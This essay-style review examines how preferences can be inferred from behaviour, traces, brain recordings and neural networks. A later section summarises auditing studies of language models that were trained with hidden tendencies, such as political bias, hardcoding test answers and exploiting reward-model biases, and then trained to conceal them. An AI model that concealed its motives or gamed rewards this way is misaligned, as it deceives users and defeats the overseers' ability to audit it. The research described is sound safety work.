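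The agreement may only reflect shared assumptions, as in the experiments by Evans and colleagues, because Lopez-Brau and colleagues told their participants that the person walked directly to a goal. Outside the laboratory, people make systematic mistakes about traces. In their review *Traces of Our Past*, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) report that people associate order with an agent from infancy and sometimes see agents where there are none. This association can disappear or even reverse if a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order.

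Some recent engineering work addresses smaller parts of the problem. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) introduces a benchmark in which a robot has to put objects where a particular user would want them, using earlier examples of that user's arrangements and the objects already in place. In *Time-Reversed Imaging*, Bacca, Conteras and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct what happened in a room up to three minutes earlier. They recorded 100 scenes in which people sat down, touched or moved things, or spilled liquids. An ordinary photograph is consistent with unlimited possible pasts, but a thermal camera can show where someone sat, and ultraviolet light can show skin oil or sunscreen. Combining the three kinds of image worked better than using any one alone. This helps to establish what a person did, such as sitting in a chair, but not whether they wanted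 to do it.

### What the observer has to know already

The first requirement is to know how the world behaves without the person. Shah gives the example of a robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles by itself, and so would conclude that Alice wants her vase dusty. Shah expected that slight errors about the world's dynamics, the relevant features or the available actions would cause large errors in the inferred reward. Shah also guessed that recording many people's behaviour over a long period would work better, though still badly.

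The observer also needs a rough idea of how long the person has been acting. When the robot assumed too short a time, RLSP's estimate of Alice's preferences became uncertain, since one or two actions could serve many goals. When the robot assumed too long a time, it still learned what to avoid but underestimated how much Alice liked apples, because someone who collected only two in 100 steps would seem not to want them much. In these small worlds a wrong assumption did little harm, because the robot fell back on its instruction, but Shah and colleagues warned that this might not hold in real environments.

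What a person leaves behind also depends on what they could have done. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but nobody arranged this, so RLSP would not discover the preference. Other people can also limit what someone achieves. A shared kitchen reflects everyone who uses it, and Lindner and colleagues note that their model assumes a single person and so ignores the constraints people impose on one another.

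Even a person with full control doesn't always leave things as they want them. Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, in which case the mess is weak evidence of how clean he would like it to be. An observer who doesn't know how busy he is may mistake neglect for indifference to mess. The timing of the observation can also mislead. RLSP assumes that Alice finished acting just as the robot arrived, so if the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it may infer that she likes living among boxes.

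### Could more traces separate preference from error?

More traces can help an observer who already has reasonable assumptions about people. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe experiments in which young children looked at a dresser with some drawers left open and worked out whether someone had known where to find an object. Traces can therefore reveal ignorance as well as goals. An elaborate result, such as a house of cards, is also hard to attribute to a momentary slip because it requires many careful actions in a row.

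Now suppose the woman at the bakery has gone away, leaving seven cake boxes and a locked biscuit tin in her kitchen. The tin suggests she was trying to stop herself from eating sweets. But an observer who concludes that she wants to eat less sugar assumes that her decision to lock the tin counts for more than her seven decisions to buy cake. That is a normative assumption, and finding more boxes or locks wouldn't establish it.

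The same is true of any collection of traces. If her planner p and reward function R produce the policy π, then

P(traces | p, R) = Σ P(traces | past) × P(past | π)

where the sum runs over all possible pasts. The planner and the reward function affect the traces only through the policy they produce together, so two explanations that share a policy give the same probability to anything she could leave behind. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, watching her can't rule out any reward function, so her traces can't either. In the vase example, an Alice who wants the vase intact and tends to choose well leaves it intact with probability 0.61. So does an Alice who wants it broken and makes the opposite choices.

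This argument also applies to diaries and letters, because writing is one of her actions. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) similarly argues that even an unlimited personal archive can't distinguish two worlds that would both produce it. The argument about her actions doesn't cover evidence about the process that produced them, such as a recording of her brain.

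## Predicting preferences from brain activity

A recording of someone's brain may hold evidence about their preferences that their actions and the traces they leave don't. Researchers can also make a recording while the person isn't choosing anything, so if they could infer preferences from it, they wouldn't need to wait for the person to act.

### A hundred snacks and fifty surprise choices

Economists often lack good data on people's choices. Hypothetical questions are a poor substitute, because people overstate what they would pay and favour options that seem virtuous. *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) tested whether brain activity in people who are not choosing can predict what they would choose.

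Volunteers who had not eaten for four hours looked at pictures of 100 snacks, three times each, in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner. fMRI tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity in thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. The volunteers knew they would have to eat some of one snack afterwards, but not that they would be choosing between snacks. After the scan, 17 of them made 50 choices between two snacks, with each snack in only one pair. They had an even chance of receiving the snack they had picked in one of these choices, so their choices had real consequences.

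For each person, the researchers fitted the model

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(γ₀ + γ · D)))

D lists the response to A minus the response to B in every voxel, and γ gives each voxel a weight. The researchers fitted the model to 48 pairs, predicted the other two, and repeated this until they had predicted all 50. With about 45,000 voxels and only 48 choices, a model could easily match every choice by chance and then fail on new ones, so they kept only the 1 per cent of voxels that best separated chosen from rejected snacks. They also penalised large weights, which set most of the remaining weights to zero.

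The predictions were right 61.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were significantly better than guessing for nine of the 17 people, when about one would be expected by chance, and little better than guessing for the other eight.

| | Nine people | Other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were right | 68.2% | 53.5% |
| Success rate the models implied | 72.9% | 72.6% |
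| Rise in actual success when the predicted probability rose by 10 points | About 8 points | None |

The last two rows concern calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. A model that gives every snack a 50 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it has no resolution, meaning that its predictions never come close to 0 or 100 per cent. A success rate mixes calibration and resolution, so it doesn't show how far to trust a particular prediction. An assistant buying a snack for someone should be much more cautious at 55 per cent than at 95 per cent.

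For the nine people, the models' more confident predictions were more often correct. In the least confident fifth of predictions, the models gave the predicted snack an average probability of 54 per cent, and people chose it 57 per cent of the time. In the most confident fifth, the figures were 93 and 84 per cent. For the other eight people, the models were just as confident, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

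Smith and colleagues could not explain why the method failed for these eight. Success was unrelated to how quickly people responded to occasional test questions in the scanner, how much their ratings of the snacks varied, or how much they moved their heads. This is a serious problem for using the method on people who can't make choices, because the only known way to check whether it works for a person is to compare its predictions with their choices.

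### How much the scanner misses

Some of the failures probably come from poor measurement. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed an experiment in which people lay in a scanner while they viewed 20 consumer goods, and later chose twice between every pair. Ranking the goods by brain activity predicted 56 per cent of choices overall, but 83 per cent of choices between the goods furthest apart in the ranking. People reversed 9.3 per cent of their choices when they faced the same pair again, so a perfect ranking could have predicted about 95 per cent.

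Webb and colleagues estimated that the measurements contained a "startling" amount of error. Such error makes activity look less closely related to choice than it is. In a simple linear regression, for instance, noise with the same variance as the signal would halve the estimated weight. Even after they allowed for the size of the differences in activity, the scans predicted choices barely as well as price and quality ratings did. Combining the scans with these ratings improved the predictions, which suggests that each contained information the other lacked.

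### A common scale for different goods

To choose between a film and a sandwich, a person may need to compare them on one scale. Webb and colleagues cite reviews covering more than 200 datasets. These reviews link activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, to the values people place on food, lotteries, donations and much else. These areas may also be active when people aren't choosing. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the age of paintings, faces and houses. Activity in the ventral striatum and part of the medial prefrontal cortex during these judgments correlated with how much the same people liked these things in a separate task.

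A brain region that responds to good food could be tracking an ingredient, such as sugar, instead of overall value. Seak, Volkmann and colleagues (2021) separated these possibilities in *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, using bundles of two milkshakes, one fatty and one sugary. Each of 24 participants made 504 choices before scanning. The researchers used these choices to work out how much of the sugary milkshake each person would give up for more of the fatty one. For example, a person might be indifferent between 5 ml of the sugary milkshake alone and 3 ml of it with 2 ml of the fatty one. Economists call a line through such equally good bundles an indifference curve.

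The researchers found five bundles on each of three curves for every participant. In the scanner, activity in the striatum, the midbrain and part of the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, was similar for bundles on the same curve and changed steadily from one curve to the next. A region that tracked only sugar would have responded differently to bundles on the same curve. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* reports a similar result in two macaque monkeys.

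This is good evidence that some brain signals combine several features of an option into one quantity, as a preference ranking requires. But the researchers drew the curves from the participants' choices, and the participants were also making choices in the scanner. The signal therefore matches the ranking their choices imply, whether or not those choices were mistakes.

### Forecasting what the public will choose

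Averaging across people removes some of the noise in brain recordings. Smith and colleagues used the average brain responses of 27 people to predict whether the group's average rating of a snack would be above the median, and were right 73 per cent of the time. Other researchers have tried to forecast the choices of people they never scanned. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* lists studies that used activity in the ventral striatum to forecast the popularity of songs, online videos and requests for small loans.

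In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people while they decided whether to help fund each of 36 documentary films on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Half of the films later reached their funding goals. The table shows how often different models correctly predicted the participants' own decisions and whether each film reached its funding goal.

| Information used | Participants' own decisions | Public outcome |
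|---|---|---|
| Participants' ratings (and, for the public outcome, their decisions) | 86.4% | 52.9% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Activity across the whole brain | 58.7% | 67% |

Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum involved in anticipating rewards, predicted which films the public would fund. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex helped predict the participants' decisions but not the public's. A second study with 32 people and another 36 films had similar results.

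These margins are modest, and simpler information might have done as well. Of the 36 films, 12 were advertised with a picture of a face, 12 with a picture of a place and 12 with text. The face films succeeded 83 per cent of the time, the place films 17 per cent and the text films 50 per cent. Someone who predicted that every face film would succeed, every place film would fail and the text films would all go the same way would have been right about 26 times in 36, or 72 per cent of the time. Nobody could have known this rule in advance, and the brain results held up after the researchers controlled for the type of picture. Still, 36 films are too few to show that scanning is the best way to forecast which ones the public will fund.

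Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, tested an explanation for why brain activity can forecast a crowd better than choices do. They divide the value of an option to a person into a part that people share and a part specific to the individual:

Value to this person = shared value + individual value

If most participants in a laboratory study are students who like experimental films, their choices may be a poor guide to the public's. A brain signal that mainly reflects the preferences they share with the public would be more useful. The researchers expected early emotional responses in the nucleus accumbens to provide such a signal, and later deliberation to bring in more individual considerations.

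Researchers reused brain scans from earlier studies of crowdfunding (32 people) and online videos (33 people), then had 2,956 people online judge the same projects and 992 judge the same videos. The scanned participants' choices accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in the projects' online popularity and less than 1 per cent for the videos. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex together accounted for 25 per cent for the projects and 22 per cent for the videos, but only the nucleus accumbens made a significant contribution.

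The researchers then divided the online groups into quarters by how closely they resembled the scanned participants in age, education and other characteristics. In the crowdfunding experiment, the scanned participants' choices forecast those of the most similar quarter but not the least similar, while activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast both. In the video experiment, the participants' choices did not significantly forecast even those of the most similar quarter. Responses in the nucleus accumbens were also more alike across people than those in the medial prefrontal cortex, as they should be if the explanation is right. In an interview with Dolan (2025), in *Neuroforecasting*, Genevsky cautioned that the findings apply mainly to decisions involving emotional reactions, and that the team had tested only two kinds of market.

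If this explanation is right, the signal forecasts crowds well partly because it leaves out what is specific to each person. That would make it less useful for learning what one person wants. In the 2017 study, people's own ratings predicted their decisions far better than their brain activity did, and adding brain activity to the ratings lowered the accuracy of the predictions from 86.4 to 85.7 per cent.

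### Wanting without liking

People usually want what they enjoy, but wanting and enjoying can occur separately. In the 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of rewards. Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues shared this view until their own experiments on rats changed their minds.

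How much a rat eats depends on how much it enjoys the food and how motivated it is to get it. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes a way to measure enjoyment separately. Researchers put a taste directly into the rat's mouth and record its facial reactions, so the rat doesn't have to approach the food or choose to eat it. Destroying dopamine pathways with a toxin, or blocking dopamine receptors with drugs, changed how much rats ate but apparently not their facial reactions to tastes.

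Raising dopamine also affected motivation and pleasure differently. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, it made rats run more eagerly towards sweet rewards, eat more and work harder for food, but did not reliably increase the reactions that indicate pleasure. In another experiment, animals with an excess of one type of dopamine receptor became less willing to work for a reward, but their pleasure reactions did not change.

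Berridge calls the motivational pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking". The distinction helps to explain why, as *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes, people with an addiction can crave a drug intensely long after it has stopped giving them pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that if dopamine caused pleasure, people whose dopamine systems had become more sensitive should instead enjoy the drug more, and might be satisfied with less of it.

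There is also wanting in the ordinary sense, without quotation marks, which *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* describes as a desire with a goal that the person can state. The woman at the bakery could crave the cake when she smells it, barely enjoy eating it, and sincerely want to eat less sugar. Her seven purchases don't distinguish these states, but evidence from her brain might. An observer would still have to decide which state, if any, counts as her preference.

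The rat experiments still rely on behaviour, because a facial reaction is behaviour, and researchers have to assume that it indicates pleasure. But manipulating the brain showed that eating and facial reactions have partly separate causes, which records of what the rats ate could not have shown.

In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Edmund Rolls doubts that wanting and liking are as separate as Berridge suggests. Rolls argues that a single specification of a goal, from genes or learning, produces both the effort to reach it and the emotion felt on reaching it. He treats Berridge's "wanting" as a learned tendency to approach rewards, which can influence deliberate actions. Even on this view, a person's choices could reflect both their goals and this tendency, so an observer would still need to tell the two apart.

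The distinction also makes the forecasting studies harder to interpret. The nucleus accumbens is a major target of the dopamine pathways behind "wanting", so its activity may reflect how strongly a video attracts people more than how much they enjoy it. An assistant that chose videos to maximise this activity might keep people watching things they don't like.

### What a decoder learns from choices

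Smith and colleagues trained their decoder, the model that turns brain activity into predictions, on people's choices. They say accurate forecasts "reveal preferences" in the sense of identifying what someone would choose. But a person acting on impulse may choose something they don't prefer.

Suppose someone trains a decoder to predict the woman's choices at the bakery door as accurately as possible from her brain activity. If she is impulsive, the decoder will give weight to whatever activity accompanies the impulse. If she really wants cake, it may give weight to different activity. In both cases, it would predict on average that she buys cake seven times in ten, which an observer could find out by watching her. The recordings might contain evidence of whether she is impulsive or really wants cake, but training a decoder only to predict purchases does not train it to distinguish the two.

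An observer who trusts some of her choices more than others could make better use of the recordings, for example by training a decoder on her choices at noon, when she can't smell the cake, and applying it to recordings from the evening. If the decoder predicted that she would go home on evenings when she actually bought cake, this would suggest that her actions conflicted with her preferences. The observer would have to assume that her noon choices express her preferences and that the same brain activity means the same thing at both times of day.

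Activity in a region associated with value also doesn't prove that someone is valuing anything. Smith and colleagues note that attention and arousal vary with value too. They used activity from the whole brain partly because any activity that correlates with value can improve a prediction. Their predictions were less accurate when they used only the ventral striatum and part of the medial prefrontal cortex.

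Suppose a region responds 80 per cent of the time when a person values what she sees and 40 per cent of the time when it merely catches her attention. If both situations are equally common, the probability that she values what she sees when the region responds is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds. The same response could be nearly conclusive evidence in an experiment that showed only appealing snacks and much less reliable in a street full of noise and traffic.

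Smith and colleagues also found that a decoder can predict choices well without detecting value. Their first ten participants chose between 200 pairs that reused the same snacks, and the decoder was right well over 80 per cent of the time. The researchers thought this accuracy was suspiciously high. With 45,000 voxels, there is a good chance that some respond to only one snack each. If a person chose crisps over nuts and nuts over raisins, the decoder could use three such voxels to identify the snacks, learn their order from the choices, and correctly predict crisps over raisins. The researchers excluded these ten people from the individual predictions and used each snack only once for everyone else.

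### Desires that never affect behaviour

One reason to look inside the brain is that a person might have desires that never influence what they do. For example, an agent might want both X and Y but be enclosed in a simple mechanism that blocks every action serving Y. Nobody could discover the desire for Y from the agent's policy, even though it is part of the agent's internal structure. People may be a little like this, since they stop themselves from acting on some desires or even talking about them. Even when such desires do affect behaviour slightly, looking inside the brain might find them faster.

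When people advertise a generous or admirable desire but never act on it, it is reasonable to suspect that they are pretending. Pretence is a less convincing explanation for desires that people hide, because nobody gains a better reputation by pretending to want something they never mention.

The dopamine experiments suggest that something similar can happen. An animal whose dopamine is blocked makes less effort to get food, but its facial reactions suggest that it would enjoy the food as much as before. But a human desire that affected neither actions nor expressions would be much harder to confirm.

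Recording brain activity may not be enough to confirm that a person has a suppressed desire for Y. Activity connected with Y could come from a desire, a memory or a fear, and an observer may need to know what the person would do without inhibition to tell which. If researchers could switch off the inhibition and the person then pursued Y, they could conclude either that the desire was already there or that they had just created it. Armstrong's machine with button X has the same ambiguity.

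### A complete diagram without labels

Besides giving the machine example, Armstrong argues more generally in *Learning human preferences* that even a complete description of a brain would not be enough to determine its owner's preferences.

A diagram of an agent might have three connected boxes labelled "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Without the labels, an observer couldn't tell from the diagram which box is "beliefs" and which is "preferences". The observer could also redraw the boxes so that the action selector contains almost everything and the other two only pass information along. This division is nearly the same as the indifferent planner, which acts as it does whatever the reward. It is also simpler than the sensible division, because the observer doesn't have to specify where one box ends and the next begins.

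Further assumptions can rule out such labels. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a part of the brain that changes with every new observation is unlikely to contain preferences. But someone has to supply these assumptions, because observation only provides the unlabelled diagram.

A reader of the essay objected that a good description of an agent might separate out its preferences anyway. For example, when two hockey teams switch ends for the second period, it is much easier to say that each now attacks the other goal than to describe all the players' movements again. Armstrong replied that the division that gives the shortest description may not separate preferences from everything else, and that researchers should investigate this empirically.

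The hockey example suggests an experiment. If the bakery moved one street over, the woman's route would change, but any brain activity that represented her goal should stay much the same. Finding such activity would be better evidence of her goal than a correlation with her purchases. However, a craving for cake would also lead her to the new address, so the experiment might find two goals, cake and health, without showing which one an assistant should serve.

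## Reading goals from artificial networks whose training is known

Reading goals from an artificial neural network avoids most of the practical obstacles to reading them from a brain. Researchers can record every number the network computes, run it again on the same input, and change any one of those numbers to see what effect it has. They also know what they trained the network to do, so they can check their reading against that. If they can't find a goal under these conditions, they have little reason to expect more success with a brain scanner.

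### Cheese or the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that steers a mouse through simulated mazes. In the mazes used for training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and headed for the corner in others. Going to the cheese and going to the corner had earned almost the same reward in training, so knowing the training target isn't enough to determine the network's goal.

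The researchers took 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split and tried to predict which one the mouse would take. Always guessing the route to the cheese was correct 71.4 per cent of the time. A simple model using three distances, including the distance from the split to the cheese, was correct 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. They concluded that the network has several goals and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues.

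The researchers then looked at the 32,768 activations about halfway through the network, which are numbers it computes while processing a maze. They form 128 grids called channels, each of which works like a map of the maze. In 11 channels, the activations were high wherever the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected the mouse's moves, the researchers replaced the activations in them with ones from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the split changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

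Raising one activation often sent the mouse past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze, but the control was only partial. The researchers scored from 0 to 1 how readily the mouse goes straight to a chosen square. On small mazes, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the real cheese scored higher, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

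These channels, which Mini and colleagues describe as representing a goal, could equally be described as representing a belief about where the cheese is. Convincing the mouse that the cheese was elsewhere would also send it to the wrong place, without changing what it wants. The cheese is a goal because the rest of the network turns its position into movement towards it. The edits relied on this process but did not show how it works.

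### Recovering beliefs from a policy

For some agents, an observer can recover something like beliefs without looking inside. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at following a wide enough range of instructions, such as "reach the kitchen, then the garage", its policy contains an accurate model of its environment.

Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of achieving any goal of that length or shorter is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The observer can then estimate every transition probability T(s′ | s, a) with an error of at most

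√( 2T(1 − T) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An observer can extract a more accurate model from a more capable agent. For a result that happens half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the model's error is at most 0.075 if n is 101, and 0.024 if n is 1,001.

The extraction works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a sticky door opens when a delivery robot pushes it. A simplified version of the procedure would be:

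1. Tell the robot that it will push the door 100 times and must make one of two things come true. If it first turns left, the door has to open more than k times. If it first turns right, the door has to open k times or fewer.
2. Note which way the robot turns. A competent robot picks the result that is more likely.
3. Repeat with different values of k. If the robot switches from left to right when k is about 70, the door opens about 70 per cent of the time.

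The observer never has to see anyone push the door. Repeating this for every state, action and result produces a complete model of the environment.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method can't work on an agent that is only good at goals it can achieve in its next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

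This procedure yields beliefs and not goals because the observer supplies the goal. The observer must already know what the robot is trying to achieve to infer from its left turn that it expects the door to open often. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the policy and the environment to find the goal, while Richens and colleagues use the policy and the goal to find the environment. An observer who has only the policy can find neither the goal nor the environment, as with Alice's call in the poker game. An experimenter could learn something about people's beliefs by paying them to pursue a stated goal, but this wouldn't reveal what they want when nobody is paying them.

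The theorem shows that the policy contains a model of the environment, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The model is of the real environment, so recovering the agent's own, possibly mistaken, beliefs also requires assuming that the agent acts nearly optimally given those beliefs. The original proof covers only agents that can see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) aims to remove this restriction.

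With an artificial network, an observer can also look for beliefs in the activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a target square on a grid. The researchers trained probes, small models that predict a fact from a network's activations, to reconstruct the agent's map of the grid. The probes were 75 per cent accurate before the agent reasoned about its move and 60 per cent afterwards. The agent's moves broadly fitted the reconstructed maps, so a move that looked like a mistake on the real grid could make sense on the agent's map. An observer can use such maps to tell a false belief from a strange goal, as with Sam and the wasabi. But the researchers could call a move sensible only because they knew which square the agent was supposed to reach.

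### Utility functions fitted to language models

Another approach is to ask a language model to choose between outcomes and fit a utility function to its answers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this for 23 models, using 500 outcomes described in text. The method assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

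P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, for example, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. More capable models gave answers that fitted a single utility function better, which *Utility Engineering* interprets as a sign that coherent values emerge as models improve.

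Later work has confirmed that such fits can predict new answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of choices on pairs left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent in every case.

Researchers dispute whether these regularities amount to values. Ajayi and Chowdhury (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, systematically varied the choices and found significant incoherence even in the most capable models. They found no sign that greater capability produces coherence, though models were less incoherent when they had time to reason. These results are compatible with the regularities if a utility function predicts answers well only while the questions keep the same form. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's preferences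 also change with the setting in which a company deploys it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the utilities fitted to a model's answers about outcomes and its behaviour when those outcomes are at stake.

Even a perfect fit would not show that the model has a goal. Richens and colleagues point out that theorists can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Fitted utility functions pass a harder test by predicting held-back answers, but they still predict only a pattern in choices. A model that had learned which answers people approve of could produce the same pattern as one with goals concerning the outcomes. Nobody knows these models' true rankings of countries or religions, so the fitted utilities cannot be checked against them.

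### Searching for something that researchers put there

In auditing experiments, researchers train a tendency into a model and then ask someone else to find it, so the correct answer is known. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of the open language model Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 tendencies. One tendency is to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is to try to make users emotionally attached to the model. Half of the versions learned their tendency from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to admit to its tendency.

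The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each version and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each version and each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many samples of the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
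| Many answers whose opening words were chosen in advance | 51.6% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools prompt the model in unusual ways, so that it produces text its training against disclosure didn't cover. None of them reads the model's activations. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent among versions that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, but lowered it by three to four percentage points among versions with the stronger training.

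The investigator did not always recognise good evidence. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can label, helped it detect a hidden bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 using chat alone. The same tool found features related to the format of programming problems in a version that cheated on them by writing in the expected test answers, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. Shifting activations towards honesty made the results worse because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have.

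Sheshadri and colleagues warn that tendencies trained in this way may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. Most of the trained tendencies are habits, such as flattering people, and an investigator can spot a habit without knowing whether it serves a goal.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for a single motivation behind many habits. Their method uses two extra copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation, which is a long list of numbers, into a written explanation. The other reconstructs the numbers from the explanation alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the explanations have to carry information about the activation. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent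 of the variation in the activations.

The researchers tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had deliberately given a particular motivation. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly score such recipes higher. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover the common cause of these behaviours. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the written explanations and less than 3 per cent without them.

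This is progress, since the auditor found a motive that the model was trained to conceal. But the result depended on knowing which layer to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for biases in reward models. When they read from a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular habits but not the motivation. The auditor also succeeded if it showed that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented biases. The researchers could treat this knowledge as a motive because they had trained the model to act on it. In a model with an unknown history, the same explanation might describe something the model has learned about but doesn't pursue.

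Another of their experiments comes closer to separating the two. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line in its instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but almost always gave an even one when the line was included. The written explanations mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these explanations, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. So the explanations described something that influenced the choice, and the model's behaviour in this setting depended on what it represented as rewarded. But the effect of the reward line was brittle, and similar edits worked only about half the time in a separate experiment with a rhyming poem.

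The explanations also contain invented details. Researchers can check a claim about what a user wrote against the conversation, but they have no such record for a claim about the model's goals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

### Where interpretability stands

Interpretability is the study of how networks produce their behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced a shift towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating its activity into text has proved easier. Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor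 its models, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for them is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. The classic example of a neuron that seemed impossible to interpret came from an image model and responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames such mixtures mostly on fixable faults in early designs. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons, even in very large models, though he calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, finding the parts of a network will be much easier, but researchers will still have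 to work out which parts represent goals.

### What carries over to people

The most useful lesson for studying people is to change something inside the system instead of only recording its activity. The strongest results came from edits that changed behaviour in a predicted direction, and the dopamine experiments on rats were convincing for the same reason.

Most of the other advantages don't apply to people. People have no known training target, and nobody has a complete record of the upbringing and experience that shaped what a person wants. Researchers can't return the woman to the bakery door with the same memories and appetite and change one thing. Measurement is also far coarser. Mini and colleagues redirected the mouse by changing one activation, whereas each of the 45,000 voxels in the snack experiment averaged over a huge number of neurons. The method that turns activations into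 text starts from copies of the system it explains, and nobody can copy a person.

People may be easier to read than language models in one respect. Some of the trouble with language models may arise because they have no stable preferences to find, so their answers change with the setting. A person has one body and one continuous life, and many of her wants, such as avoiding pain, persist wherever she is. If language models lack stable preferences, failure on them would be weaker evidence that the methods will fail on brains than failure on a system known to have a single stable goal. The maze network doesn't provide that test either, since its training left it with at least two goals.

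## Predicting the choices of people who cannot be asked

Hospitals regularly have to work out the preferences of people who can't express them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Doctors saved her life, but a lack of oxygen had severely injured her brain. Six months later she depends on tube feeding and is in a persistent vegetative state, meaning that she is sometimes awake but shows no sign of awareness. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

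In many countries, whoever decides for a patient who cannot decide for herself should use substituted judgement, which means choosing what she would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, had she been able to, from the moral claim that this decision is the right one. Evidence about what she would have decided can come from her earlier writing, her relatives, or statistics about similar people.

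### Earlier written wishes

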